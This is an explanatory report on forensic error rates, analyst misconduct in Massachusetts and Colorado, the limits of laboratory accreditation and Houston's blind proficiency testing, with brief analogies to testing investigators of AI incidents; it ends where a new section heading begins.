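Having a second examiner check each match should lower the error rate, but nobody knows by how much. In the 2011 study, five of the six false matches involved pairs that a large majority of examiners had correctly excluded, so a second examiner who did not know the first examiner's conclusion would probably have caught them. The Justice Department proposed multiplying the two examiners' error rates, which would lower the rate from 1 in 604 to about 1 in 365,000. PCAST objected that this works only if the errors are unrelated, and both examiners can make the same mistake on a misleading print. In the Mayfield case, for example, four experts made the same false match.

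### Firearms and the "inconclusive" answer

A gun leaves marks on the bullets and cartridge cases it fires, and a firearms examiner judges whether two sets of marks came from the same gun. Early studies found almost no errors, but in many of them the right gun was always among the choices, so an examiner only had to pick the closest match. Across four such studies, examiners made 1 false match in about 5,100 conclusive answers.

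In a 2014 study, the Ames Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory with no ties to the police, gave 218 examiners 15 separate problems each. In each problem, they had to decide whether one cartridge case came from the same gun as three test-fired ones. They weren't told that the gun was the same in 5 problems and different in 10. On the different-gun problems, examiners made 1,421 correct exclusions and 22 false matches, and answered "inconclusive" 735 times.

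The error rate depends heavily on what happens to those 735 answers:

| Treatment of "inconclusive" | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | 22 of 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Left out | 22 of 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Counted as an error | 757 of 2,178 | 34.8% |

Black-box studies almost always count inconclusive answers as correct, according to *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022). This can be defended because some marks are too poor to support a conclusion, and counting caution as a mistake would reward guessing. PCAST preferred to leave inconclusive answers out of the error rate because the evidence used against a defendant is usually a definite match. It gave the example of a method that produces 990 inconclusive answers and 10 false matches in 1,000 tries. Reporting a 1% error rate for that method would be misleading, because every definite answer was wrong.

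*The Neglected Error* (2024) cites the psychologist Nicholas Scurich, who argued that an inconclusive answer should not be "a pass", and warns that examiners can lower their apparent rate of wrong exclusions by choosing it. Fingerprint results need the same caution. In the 2011 study, examiners called 31.1% of the same-finger comparisons inconclusive, according to counts in *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies in forensic science* (2019). They wrongly excluded another 7.5%, which leaves about 61% correctly matched. PCAST's figure of 92.5% is correct only if "inconclusive" counts as a success.

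The dispute can't be settled with a single error rate, because a false match can convict an innocent gun owner, while an unnecessary "inconclusive" fails to clear one. The best remedy is to publish all the counts, so that readers can calculate the rate they need. Researchers could also ask independent experts beforehand which samples contain enough detail for a conclusion, and count "inconclusive" as an error only for those samples.

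An average error rate can also hide large differences between examiners. In the Ames study, five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false matches. They were wrong in about 40% of their different-gun problems, compared with about 0.1% for the other examiners. *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021) found false match rates of 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases, and 13 examiners made almost half of all the errors. A discipline's error rate is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the particular examiner who testifies, who needs individual testing.

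### How much a perfect score proves

An examiner who makes no errors in a test has not shown that their error rate is zero. Suppose the true rate is *p*. The chance of getting one problem right is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting *n* unrelated problems right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

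The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the bound is about 3/*n*. For 10 tests, the exact bound is 25.9% and the approximation is 30%. For 300 tests, the exact bound is 0.99% and the approximation is 1%. An examiner who gave ten correct answers out of ten could therefore still have an error rate of about one in four, and a claim of an error rate below 1 in 1,000 would require about 3,000 tests without a mistake.

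The same applies to AI investigators. If a public laboratory gives an examiner ten transcripts of incidents whose causes the tester planted, and the examiner identifies all ten causes, the result is encouraging but weak evidence of the examiner's accuracy. More transcripts help only if they differ. Three hundred copies of the clinic's problem, with small changes of wording, test the same skill and show little about how well the examiner would handle an incident with an unfamiliar cause.

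### Replies from prosecutors and practitioners

On the day the 2016 report came out, the Justice Department said that the advisers had overlooked "numerous published research studies" that seemed to meet their criteria, and that this discredited the report as a thorough evaluation. The advisers asked the department and others to name the studies. According to an addendum (PCAST, 2017), 26 parties replied and cited more than 400 papers, most of which the advisers had already reviewed. In late December the department told the advisers that it had no further studies to offer.

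The National District Attorneys Association (2016), which represents 2,500 elected and appointed prosecutors, wrote to President Obama to object to the report's logic. Many forensic organisations accepted that black-box studies were useful but said a method could be valid without them. None described another way to establish that a judgment-based method works. Hair specialists pointed to a century of research on how hair varies between people, and said that their unknown error rate did not make the discipline "any less scientific". That research can show that a comparison is worth trying, but it can't show how often examiners get the comparison wrong, which was the question.

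Fingerprint specialists feared that, with limited research money, repeated black-box studies would crowd out work on turning examiners' judgment into measurable steps. PCAST largely agreed for fingerprints, where studies had already measured accuracy, but not for disciplines without such studies. Firearms specialists defended studies in which examiners sort a whole set of bullets, because real cases often begin that way. That justifies testing how well examiners sort bullets, but in court they usually claim that a bullet came from one particular gun.

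In January 2021 the Justice Department published a longer rebuttal, which again denied that black-box studies are the only way to establish that such a method is valid. By then, however, it had adopted rules that bar its examiners from claiming that a print or bullet came from one source to the exclusion of all others, claiming a zero error rate, or citing the number of examinations they have done as a measure of accuracy. The FBI's hair examiners had routinely made such claims. The rules bind the department's own examiners, but state and local laboratories do most American casework.

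### The courts in 2025 and 2026

PCAST left decisions about admitting evidence to judges. Most have continued to admit fingerprint and firearms comparisons, though some now limit how examiners may word their conclusions. In 2023 Maryland's highest court ruled that a trial judge should not have let an examiner give an unqualified opinion that bullets came from the defendant's gun. In 2025 the Oregon Court of Appeals went further and held that prosecutors had not shown the usual method of matching bullets to guns to be scientifically valid.

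Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence is the main standard for expert testimony in federal courts. An amendment that took effect in December 2023 made explicit that the party offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements, and that the expert's opinion must reflect a reliable application of the method to the facts. The committee that drafted the amendment advised forensic experts to avoid claims of absolute certainty when their method is subjective and so open to error. That advice addresses the hair examiners' mistake, but a judge still needs an error rate to decide whether a more modest claim is justified.

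The federal judiciary also proposed a new Rule 707, which was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. It would apply the Rule 702 standard to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. A lawyer who wanted to present an AI tool's reading of the clinic's transcript without a human examiner to question would have to show that the tool's method is reliable.

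## Misconduct in Massachusetts and Colorado and the limits of accreditation

Black-box studies measure how often examiners make honest mistakes. They can't account for misconduct such as skipping tests, stealing samples or deleting data. Two chemists in Massachusetts and a DNA analyst in Colorado committed misconduct of this kind for years. The Massachusetts laboratories were not accredited and the Colorado laboratory was, so comparing the cases gives a rough idea of what accreditation prevents.

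### Annie Dookhan

Dookhan worked from 2003 at a state drug laboratory in Boston, which tested suspected drugs for police departments. Two chemists tested each sample. The first did quick preliminary tests, such as adding a chemical and watching for a colour change. The second ran part of the sample through an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies each compound in it. According to the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Investigation of the Drug Laboratory at the William A. Hinton State Laboratory* (2014), Dookhan admitted skipping some of the required tests, a practice chemists call "dry-labbing". When the instrument did not find the drug she expected, she sometimes tampered with the sample so that it would.

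Dookhan's output should have exposed her misconduct. She analysed 8,391 samples in 2004 and 8,777 in 2005, while the next most productive chemist averaged 3,640 a year. In 2009 the US Supreme Court ruled that chemists had to testify in person about their results, and everyone's output fell because they spent time in court. Dookhan's soon recovered. In 2010 she analysed 6,466 samples, nearly twice as many as anyone else, while also spending about 200 hours at court.

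The laboratory had a growing backlog and too few chemists, and its managers valued her speed. She trained new staff, signed off quality records and had the alarm code. Her supervisor, Charles Salemi, worried that she was rushing. In January 2010 he and the head of the evidence office checked a month of her paperwork, along with two colleagues' so that she wouldn't feel targeted. They found some blanks on her forms and told her to fill them in. They did not open the instrument data, which, for one of the samples they checked, showed no cocaine in two runs and then a very strong cocaine signal in a third.

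Statistics on her results would not have exposed her either. She reported that 3.8% of her samples contained no illegal drug, which was within the range for the laboratory's 19 chemists (2.2% to 8.5%). Most samples that police send in do contain illegal drugs, so a chemist who guesses that a sample contains one is usually right.

Her colleagues came closer to uncovering the misconduct. One of them, Michael Lawler, secretly monitored her discarded microscope slides and her supply of test chemicals to see whether she was doing the slowest test. When he told the chemists' union, an official warned him about defaming a fellow member, and he stopped. Others reported that she had forged their initials. These complaints went to the same few managers, and staff had no formal way to take them outside the laboratory.

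### Sonja Farak

Farak worked at the state's other health department drug laboratory, in Amherst. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office drew on her grand jury testimony in *Investigative Report Pursuant to Commonwealth v. Cotto* (2016). By early 2005 she had begun taking the laboratory's *standards*, the drugs of known identity that chemists use for comparison. She said she was under the influence of methamphetamine at work nearly every day for four years. When the standards ran low, she moved on to police evidence, and in 2012 to other chemists' samples. She also cooked crack cocaine in the laboratory.

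Farak hid the thefts by altering weights in the computer inventory and replacing what she took with baking soda, soap chips or candle wax. She insisted that her test results were accurate, but admitted that many samples would weigh less or turn out to be counterfeit if retested.

Her supervisor had considered her meticulous until her last few months. Before July 2012, nobody regularly audited the standards, and any employee could enter the laboratory at any hour without leaving a record.

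The State Police took over the laboratory that month and inspected it in October to prepare it for accreditation. Farak testified that she smoked crack on the morning of the visit and again at lunchtime, before a 15- to 20-minute interview in which the inspectors noticed nothing. A colleague caught her three months later after finding two samples missing while matching drug certificates to samples, a routine task.

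### Missy Woods

Yvonne "Missy" Woods analysed DNA for decades for the Colorado Bureau of Investigation, the state's detective agency. Its laboratory was accredited. Investigators accused her of deleting data that showed she had not dealt with problems in her tests, and of changing other data to hide this. Gionet and McRae of CBS News (2026) report in *Former Colorado DNA analyst pleads guilty to manipulating data* that in more than 30 sexual assault cases she allegedly deleted values and reported no male DNA, although there was male DNA or possible contamination that called for another test. No defendant has a reason to challenge such a report, and the victim cannot know that it is wrong.

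As with Dookhan, there were early warnings about Woods. ABC News' *Former Colorado crime analyst gets 10-year prison sentence for manipulating DNA data* (2026) reports that a colleague questioned her testing in 2014, and that the bureau temporarily took her off DNA cases in 2018 after she was accused of manipulating data. She returned to casework until September 2023, when an intern noticed missing information in one of her 2018 cases. According to an arrest affidavit, Woods told investigators that she had changed data to finish cases faster.

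The bureau asked South Dakota's investigators to handle the criminal inquiry because the suspect was its own employee. Its review covered more than 1,000 cases from 1994 to 2023. The Associated Press reported in *Former Colorado analyst pleads guilty in DNA testing scandal* (2026) that her work had called the validity of more than 500 cases into question. State officials have said the response could cost more than $11 million. Michael Clark, who had spent 12 years in prison for murder, went free in 2025 after his lawyers argued that Woods had mishandled the DNA evidence, though prosecutors want to try him again. In two other homicide cases, prosecutors accepted plea deals with shorter sentences because they feared her involvement would lead to acquittals.

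In June 2026 Woods pleaded guilty to cybercrime, perjury, forgery and attempting to influence a public servant, and prosecutors dropped 100 other counts. In September a judge sentenced her to 10 years in prison.

In a statement carried by ABC News, the bureau called Woods's conduct intentional criminal fraud that did not reflect its practices. The outside auditors who examined the bureau's laboratories in 2025 put much more of the responsibility on management. *When Safeguards Falter*, a trade article by Madrid and Luther, who work for a company that sells DNA-testing products, summarises the findings. The 2018 review had acknowledged the concerns about Woods, but nobody passed the review up to the bureau's executives. Technical staff could not see the laboratory's reports of quality problems, so an analyst who noticed something odd could not check whether others had noticed it too. The article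 also describes a reluctance to question analysts who had been trusted for years and produced a lot of work.

### What an accreditation audit checks

An accreditor's assessors review a laboratory's written procedures, management, staff qualifications, equipment, security and safety. For ISO/IEC 17025, they also ask whether the laboratory has validated its methods, and they watch people at work. They then read a sample of case files to see whether the examiners followed the procedures.

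Accreditation checks work well against carelessness and poor organisation. An assessor can see that a balance is overdue for calibration or that a form has no second signature. But a case file contains only what the examiner put in it. If Woods deleted a value, the remaining pages could still agree with each other. To find the gap, an assessor would have to compare the report with the instrument's raw output, which assessors rarely do. The paper check on Dookhan failed in the same way.

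Sampling is another weakness of accreditation. If an analyst has falsified 3% of her cases and an assessor picks five of her case files at random, the chance that at least one is falsified is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%, and the assessor would still have to recognise it. The assessor would need to read about 100 of her files to have a 95% chance of seeing a falsified one.

Only blind proficiency tests, like those at Houston's laboratory, are likely to catch a chemist who skips analyses on busy days. The tests also need to include samples with no drug in them, because a chemist who guesses "cocaine" will pass if every sample is cocaine.

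Laboratories pay their accreditors, so an accreditor that withdraws a certificate loses a customer. In 2004 a commission set up by the Massachusetts governor estimated that accrediting the Boston laboratory would cost $10,000 to $25,000 a year, not counting the extra staff, training and equipment it would need. Accreditors do sometimes withdraw certificates, as they did with the state laboratory in Connecticut and later with the one in Washington, D.C. But the arrangement gives them little reason to look for deliberate fraud, which is expensive to find and embarrassing for the client.

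A company that certifies investigators of AI incidents would be in the same position. If it checked only that each report had the right headings and signatures, an examiner who had never opened the transcript could pass. In the case of the clinic that lost its bookings, the certifier would have to check whether the transcript and the database log support the finding in the finished report.

### What a laboratory must do after it finds a problem

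ISO/IEC 17025 also sets out what a laboratory must do when it discovers faulty work. Depending on the risk, the laboratory must halt the work and withhold reports. It must also assess the effect on earlier results and, where necessary, notify the customer, usually the police, and recall the work. The standard does not require the laboratory to tell the person its result helped to convict. In the United States, that duty falls mainly on prosecutors, who must disclose evidence that favours the defence.

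Managers in Boston did not act promptly. In June 2011 the evidence office found that Dookhan had taken 90 samples without signing them out, and within days someone had forged a colleague's initials in the logbook to cover the gap. Her managers kept the matter to themselves for more than five months. They also asked her to write the laboratory's new procedures. She analysed another 155 samples in the first month, and by February 2012 she had testified in court 32 more times.

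The health department, which ran the laboratory, eventually assigned a lawyer to investigate only the 90 samples. The managers assured him that Dookhan's work was sound, although they had heard about the forgeries and nobody had retested anything. Prosecutors first heard in late January 2012, seven months after the discovery. The department told them about a "possible breach of protocol" and left out a second batch of 30 samples that Dookhan had also taken. A department lawyer had emailed prosecutors the list of those 30, then written about an hour and a half later to say it had been a mistake.

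Money may have played a part. The laboratory received a federal grant that required it to report allegations of serious misconduct, and the Inspector General suggested that managers feared losing the funds. The managers' report to the grant's administrators mentioned only "an isolated incident". A reporting requirement is weak when those who must report could lose money by doing so and no outsider can check what they report.

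The State Police took over the laboratory on 1 July 2012, and two employees spoke to them two days later. Dookhan confessed on 28 August, and the governor closed the laboratory on 30 August. Dookhan pleaded guilty to 27 charges in 2013 and received a sentence of three to five years.

By then the delay had made the damage much harder to repair. Nearly all of the 6,466 samples from 2010 came after the paper check in January of that year. The Inspector General's office wanted to retest 3,347 of the laboratory's samples because their results looked inconsistent, but police departments had already destroyed about 650 of them in the normal course of business. The state set aside $30 million for the legal consequences, and the backlog at the State Police laboratory grew so large that judges routinely dismissed new drug cases.

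Notifying defendants took even longer. The Committee for Public Counsel Services' *Bridgeman Petitioners and CPCS Reply Brief* (2016), filed by the state's public defence agency and others, accused district attorneys of declining to identify the affected people until they were sued. In 2015 the state's highest court had refused to overturn all the convictions at once. In January 2017, more than four years after the laboratory closed, Chief Justice Gants noted in *Bridgeman v. District Attorney for the Suffolk District* (2017) that over 20,000 eligible defendants had still not sought relief. The court gave the district attorneys until April to sort through their lists and say which convictions they wanted to defend. They dropped almost all of them, and the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2017) announced the dismissal of 21,587 cases.

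Most of those samples probably did contain drugs, since the other chemists found few negatives. The dismissals therefore helped many guilty people as well as the innocent, because after so long nobody could reliably tell them apart.

In Farak's case the state's lawyers added to the delay by withholding therapy records, which showed that she had used drugs for longer than they had acknowledged. In 2018 the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that her tampering had compromised thousands of convictions and that prosecutors' misconduct had made the damage worse, and it dismissed the tainted cases. By then Farak had served an 18-month sentence.

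A body that investigates AI incidents will at some point have to withdraw an examiner's findings. It can review that examiner's old cases only if it has kept its own copies of the transcripts, and it also needs a list of everyone who relied on each finding. At the clinic, that list would include the patients as well as the software company that received the report.

### What accreditation improved

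Of the Massachusetts health department's 18 laboratories, only the one in Boston lacked accreditation even though an accreditor existed for its field. Its official policies filled one 24-page document from 2004, and chemists made up other procedures themselves. When chemists ran a sample through the instrument several times, the laboratory gave prosecutors only the final result, even if earlier results had differed. The Inspector General's office found 2,337 samples that needed retesting for that reason, and it partly blamed the lack of accreditation for the laboratory's missing procedures. The office found no other chemist who had falsified results.

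At Amherst, practice changed after the State Police began moving the laboratory towards accreditation. Chemists now had to run a blank to clean the instrument after every sample instead of every five or ten. The supervisor had been making some of the standards from drugs that police had submitted as evidence, but stopped after the October 2012 audit. Sometime after the audit, he noticed that some purchased standards were running low and questioned Farak and a colleague. Both denied knowing anything, and he did not pursue it.

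Accreditation can also support independence. To satisfy its accreditor, the State Police laboratory had to show that its drug unit was autonomous within the police, and the laboratory director controlled its budget.

These are improvements in procedure, and neither Massachusetts investigation measured whether test results became more accurate. Besides compulsory accreditation, the Inspector General recommended proficiency tests from an outside supplier, a confidential way for staff to report misconduct, and a supervisor's review of the data behind every sample. A colour test leaves no data to review once the colour has faded, so the Inspector General advised laboratories to photograph the test, have a second chemist watch it, or use an instrument that prints a record.

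## Houston's independent laboratory and its blind tests

Houston's police laboratory collapsed ten years before the Boston drug laboratory did. The city moved the work to a new organisation outside the police department, and in 2015 that organisation began hiding fake cases among its examiners' real ones. Few other crime laboratories have tried this and published the results.

### The police laboratory

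In late 2002 a local television station asked outside scientists to review some of the laboratory's DNA work, and they found elementary mistakes. An outside audit followed, and in December the police department suspended the DNA section.

One of the doubtful cases was Josiah Sutton's. A jury had convicted him in 1999 of a rape that took place when he was 16, after a police examiner said that his DNA matched the evidence. The laboratory reported that the matching pattern had a frequency of 1 in 694,000. But the evidence contained DNA from several people, and a far larger share of men could have contributed to it. A new test in 2003 excluded Sutton, who had served more than four years of a 25-year sentence. Another Houston man, George Rodriguez, had gone to prison partly because of faulty testimony about body fluids and hair. DNA cleared him too, and he settled his lawsuit for $3.1 million.

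The city hired Michael Bromwich, a former Inspector General of the Justice Department, to investigate. His team reviewed about 3,500 old cases and finished in 2007. He found that the DNA section had worked for years without a supervisor, under a leaking roof, with poorly trained staff and a technical leader who had never done DNA casework. Drug examiners had reported results for tests they had not done. Police and city leaders had underfunded the laboratory, and no outsider had inspected the DNA section before the 2002 audit.

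### Moving the work out

The city created the Houston Forensic Science Center in 2012, and the centre took over the laboratory in April 2014, according to the case-study site Forensic Legibility. It is a local government corporation, a Texas legal form that lets a city set up a separate non-profit company to do public work. The mayor appoints nine directors with the city council's approval, and the directors appoint the president. Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026), the papers for a May meeting, shows that they make this appointment every year. The president, Peter Stout, also has a five-year contract, and the agenda included a private discussion of whether to renew it. The police department remains the main customer, but the police chief can't appoint or dismiss the head of the laboratory.

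Many of the staff came from the old police laboratory. Of the 11 firearms examiners who took part in blind tests up to 2021, six had trained there.

The centre limited what examiners learn about a case. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* (Thompson and Casarez, 2020) describes a unit of case managers, fully staffed since December 2015, who collect evidence from the police and answer most of the detectives' questions. Toxicology examiners could once open the whole police file. They now receive a bar-coded tube and the type of offence, which they need because deaths require extra tests. DNA examiners still see more, since a victim's account may tell them which part of a shirt to test. The separation is incomplete because officers write notes on the packaging. The laboratory's software also could not hide individual fields, so the centre could not use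 sequential unmasking.

Thompson and Casarez had both served on the centre's board, and its own staff wrote most of the other published accounts of its blind tests. But the centre also publishes a lot of raw material. It streams its board meetings and puts the papers online, along with its 86-page *Quality Manual* (2025). The May 2026 papers include the number of blind tests in each discipline and the share of court testimony that colleagues monitored, which was 85% from January to April. At a 2023 meeting, according to the minutes, a quality specialist told the directors in public about two breaches of procedure by examiners.

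### How a fake case gets in

The centre's Quality Division makes most of the fake cases. It reports to senior management and is separate from the testing sections. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the method for each discipline.

For a drink-driving case, the staff buy tubes of blood with a known alcohol concentration, remove the supplier's label and put the tubes in the kit that Houston police use. They invent a driver using a fake-name website and choose a real street from an online map. They then take a genuine case number from the police records system. The number has to fit the date, because police numbers run in sequence and an odd one would reveal the test. The kit goes to the police property room, where it gets a bar code, and a case manager brings it back with the real evidence. The request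 for testing appears under the name of a real officer who has agreed to this. The Quality Division warns the officer about the case, because the officer might otherwise tell an examiner on the phone that they had never heard of it.

Blind tests in other disciplines take more ingenuity to prepare. For fingerprints, staff volunteers handle tools or drinks cans, and the county sheriff's office adds their prints to the local database under false names. Staff ask people they know to call and text a cheap mobile phone for a while to give it a plausible history. The firearms manager fires bullets into a water tank, but water leaves them cleaner than bullets from a real shooting, so the manager once used a cow's liver instead. Staff mark some bullets in ultraviolet ink, invisible to the examiner, to keep track of which gun fired each one.

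Examiners know that the centre runs blind tests but not which cases are tests. Under a standing bet with Stout, anyone who correctly reports a fake case receives a $10 coffee-shop gift card, and anyone who reports a real one owes him a dollar. The Quality Division then asks how the examiner knew. Some toxicology examiners had noticed that the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer's, so the staff began filling them in with their non-dominant hand. A fingerprint examiner pointed out that nobody holds a crowbar the way the volunteer had. One firearms examiner correctly reported a fake case because, she said, the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before.

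The table shows how many blind tests examiners completed from September 2015 to December 2018, how many of those they recognized as tests, and how the monthly number of new tests has changed since.

| Discipline | Completed, 2015–2018 | Spotted | Monthly target, 2018 | Submitted, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 | 14 | 12 |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 30 | 7 |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | 10 | none listed |
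| Developing fingerprints | 34 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| DNA and body fluids | 16 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Phones, audio and video | 14 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 861 | 51 | 70 | 25 |

Examiners recognized about 6% of the blind tests as tests. The true figure is probably a little higher, since an examiner with a vague suspicion may not report it. The share was highest for drugs and firearms, because examiners know the local street drugs and the laboratory's own guns well. The Quality Division now uses drugs and guns that the police were about to destroy. Anyone who tests an investigator by planting a known fault in an AI system's records will have the same trouble making the fault look ordinary.

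The fall from 70 blind tests a month to 25 has received much less attention than the programme's early growth. The 2018 targets were 5% of each section's completed cases, so smaller caseloads in some sections may explain part of the fall. But the centre expects to complete about 22,000 requests a year, and 25 tests a month is less than 1.5% of that. Fingerprint examiners completed no blind comparison tests in March or April 2026.

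### What the examiners got right

Hundl and colleagues reported that every completed test was satisfactory, a rating that covers more than correct answers. An examiner who develops no prints on an object still gets a satisfactory result if they used the right sequence of techniques. In one phone case, the examiner captured only some of the text messages because of the way the phone displayed them.

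When a problem arises in a blind test, the centre looks for the cause and changes the procedure, as it does with any other quality problem. After the phone case, it rewrote its instructions for copying messages by hand. After a supervisor and an examiner both missed a ticked box asking for fingerprint work on a drug package, it added a third check. The testers made some of the mistakes themselves. An examiner reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine, and further tests showed that the Quality Division had probably contaminated the sample.

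Blind samples also proved useful in 2016, when a refrigerator holding 529 toxicology samples failed for almost four hours. Sixteen of the samples were blind tests with known alcohol levels. Examiners found those levels unchanged, which gave the centre good evidence that the other samples were sound.

Thompson and Casarez report that toxicology examiners gave the expected result on all 317 blind samples completed by July 2018, 228 with alcohol and 89 without. By the earlier calculation for perfect scores, these results support an error rate below about 1.3% for samples with alcohol and 3.3% for those without. Stout has said he is aiming for one error in 5,000. Demonstrating that rate would take about 15,000 tests without a mistake, or 50 years at 25 tests a month.

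The firearms results are less reassuring. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) analysed 51 blind cases from December 2015 to June 2021. Examiners made no false matches and never ruled out the right gun. But they answered "inconclusive" in 106 of 143 comparisons (74%) where the items came from different guns, and in 119 of 386 (31%) where they came from the same gun. Bullet comparisons were inconclusive more often than cartridge case comparisons (62% against 22%).

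The record of no false matches is based on only 37 definite answers in comparisons involving different guns. If those answers were independent, the actual rate of false matches could be as high as 8%. Many of the comparisons came from the same case, so the answers weren't fully independent and the uncertainty is larger. The firearms manager who helped make the tests also judged the results, although PCAST had advised that people with no stake in the outcome should run such studies.

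Neuman and colleagues argue that "inconclusive" is often the correct answer and compare it to the smallest amount of a drug that a toxicology instrument can detect. The centre also made the cases hard on purpose. It used Glock pistols, which mark bullets poorly, and about half the comparisons came from cases involving two guns of the same type, so the 74% figure probably overstates how often examiners fail to reach an answer in ordinary work. Even so, whenever examiners ruled out a gun as the source of a bullet, they relied on features common to its whole type, such as the number of grooves in the barrel, and never on the fine scratches that are supposed to distinguish one gun from another. Somebody who owns the same model as the murder weapon couldn't count on this method to clear them.

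The centre also uses blind verification in a few firearms cases. In 8 of the 40 blind checks completed by the end of 2018, the two examiners disagreed at first. In ordinary checks, the second examiner can see the first one's notes. Neuman and colleagues found only one such disagreement since 2018 among the blind test cases, at least 26 of which were completed after that year. The numbers are small and the cases differ, but the gap is what one would expect if knowing a colleague's answer makes examiners more likely to agree with it, as several reviewers suspected in the Mayfield case. The one disagreement involved two distorted bullets. The second examiner had correctly called them a match, but after a discussion both examiners settled on "inconclusive".

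The largest published analysis of the fingerprint tests covers 376 prints in 144 blind cases, according to CSAFE (2025), a forensic statistics research centre that funded the work. The fingerprint specialists Ray and Langenburg noted on their podcast that examiners made no false matches. However, the tests don't reproduce the conditions in which the FBI's examiners made their error in the Mayfield case, because the volunteers' prints are in the local database, where the computer can find them. Testers could imitate the Mayfield search by submitting prints from volunteers who are not on file.

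The published DNA tests also left out mixtures of several people's DNA, which are the hardest samples to interpret. Each sample came from one person, whereas Dror and Hampikian found examiners disagreeing about a mixture.

### Tests that examiners know about

Accreditors require proficiency tests but not blind ones, and most laboratories buy declared tests, which examiners know are tests, from a commercial supplier. These arrive with unfamiliar packaging and paperwork and cover a narrow range of evidence, such as a drug in powder form but not as crystals. Neuman and colleagues add that the expected answer in a firearms test is nearly always a match or an exclusion, so examiners are rarely tested on evidence too poor to support either conclusion.

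Suppliers have little reason to make the tests harder, because a laboratory that fails one has to explain the failure to its accreditor. PCAST quoted the president of Collaborative Testing Services, a major supplier, as saying that "easy tests are favored by the community". In 2002 a former Scotland Yard fingerprint examiner told a federal court that his own experts would "fall about laughing" at the tests the FBI gave its examiners.

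The best direct comparison of declared and blind tests comes from medicine. The US Centers for Disease Control sent clinical laboratories declared tests and hid blind ones among their routine samples. Most of the laboratories had perfect scores on the declared tests, but the same laboratories scored at least 27 percentage points lower on the blind ones. Some had given the declared samples to their most experienced staff, analysed them repeatedly or sent them to another laboratory for a second opinion. A national proficiency study in 1977 found that false positives and false negatives were more common on blind samples. Both studies are decades old and instruments have improved since, but people probably still take more care when they know they are being tested.

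Declared tests are still useful for comparing laboratories, because a supplier can send the same samples to hundreds of them. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* describes a large study in which the examiners knew they were taking part. Hiding the study from so many people in different organisations would have created "nearly insurmountable logistical challenges".

### Why few laboratories copy Houston

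Labour is a bigger obstacle to blind testing than supplies, because it costs much more. In 2018 Houston spent about $30,000 on materials for blind tests, nearly all of it on blood tubes, and about $28,000 on declared tests. Five members of the Quality Division shared the work of blind testing, and Hundl and colleagues concluded that a laboratory needs at least two people working on it full time. The fake cases also take up examiners' time. The centre spends about $1,600 on an average request, so 300 fake ones a year use nearly half a million dollars' worth of its capacity.

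To run the tests, a laboratory also needs the police to provide case numbers, access to their property room, old guns and drugs, and officers who will let it use their names. Houston's laboratory is outside the police department but depends on the department's goodwill to test its own examiners. By 2020 the laboratory had not obtained permission to put test profiles in the state or national DNA databases, and its firearms staff have to work around the national database of cartridge cases so that a fake crime doesn't become linked to a real gun.

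Blind testing is hardest for small laboratories. Many have no separate quality staff, and where only two examiners compare fingerprints, one would have to prepare the other's test. Even in Houston, which had ten such examiners in 2019, each volunteer's prints could be used in at most ten tests before an examiner saw them twice.

Laboratories could share test samples, as Houston did in 2018 when it gave blood tubes to several others. An outside supplier would find it harder to imitate local habits. In a Dutch police trial in 2015 and 2016, researchers hid 21 test comparisons of cartridge cases among 779 real cases. Examiners spotted three because each contained cartridge cases from more than one gun of the same calibre, which they rarely saw.

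### Money and delays

The centre has its own board but gets most of its money from the city. In April 2026 Stout and Castillo (2026), the president and vice president, asked a city council committee for $38.8 million for the next financial year, up from $34.9 million. They said the centre spends $1,600 per request and estimated that a laboratory with its mix of work should spend about $2,200. They warned that if the centre received less than it requested, backlogs would grow and it would have to stop sending work to outside laboratories. It would also have to halt its takeover of the police property room, which would put evidence storage under the laboratory's control.

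The city approved a 7% increase, about $1.5 million short of the board's budget, according to a summary of the July board meeting in GatherGov's *Houston, Texas Development News* (2026). The meeting's agenda included a vote on a revised budget. In April, Sen. John Cornyn's office announced federal grants of nearly $2.8 million for DNA backlogs, which the centre shares with Harris County.

On 2 July 2026 the Houston Forensic Science Center reported average waits of 140 days for a firearms comparison, 81 days for a sexual assault kit and 242 days for a blood test covering both alcohol and drugs. A blind firearms test presumably waits in the same queue as real cases, so the centre may not find out for months that an examiner has developed a bad habit. The examiner may work on many real cases in the meantime.

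Staff shortages are part of the cause. In July 2025 the centre was sending some guns to a federal agency for test-firing because it lacked staff, according to that month's board papers. Houston Landing's *Houston forensic crime lab not alone in facing extensive evidence backlog* reports that Stout has also blamed turnover, the rising cost of some tests, a change in the state's marijuana law and the time examiners spend at court. In the first four months of 2026, examiners spent 61 hours giving evidence and 283 hours waiting to do so.

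Others blame the management. KPRC 2's *Testing facing longer delays at Houston Forensic Science Center* (2023) reported that the firearms backlog had grown by 87 cases in a year, and quoted the head of the police officers' union and the district attorney criticising the delays. Forensic Magazine's *DA Says City Can't Prioritize Murder Cases Because of Crime Lab Backlog* describes how the district attorney called on the city that year to fund the centre fully, and the mayor replied that it had received everything it had asked for. The union later demanded Stout's resignation, according to Houston Landing's *Houston police union calls for forensic crime lab president to resign*. He was still president in July 2026. In a police laboratory, the same demand would have gone to the police chief. But independence does not protect the centre from a small budget, and blind tests are easy to cut when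 detectives are waiting for results.

### The Texas Forensic Science Commission

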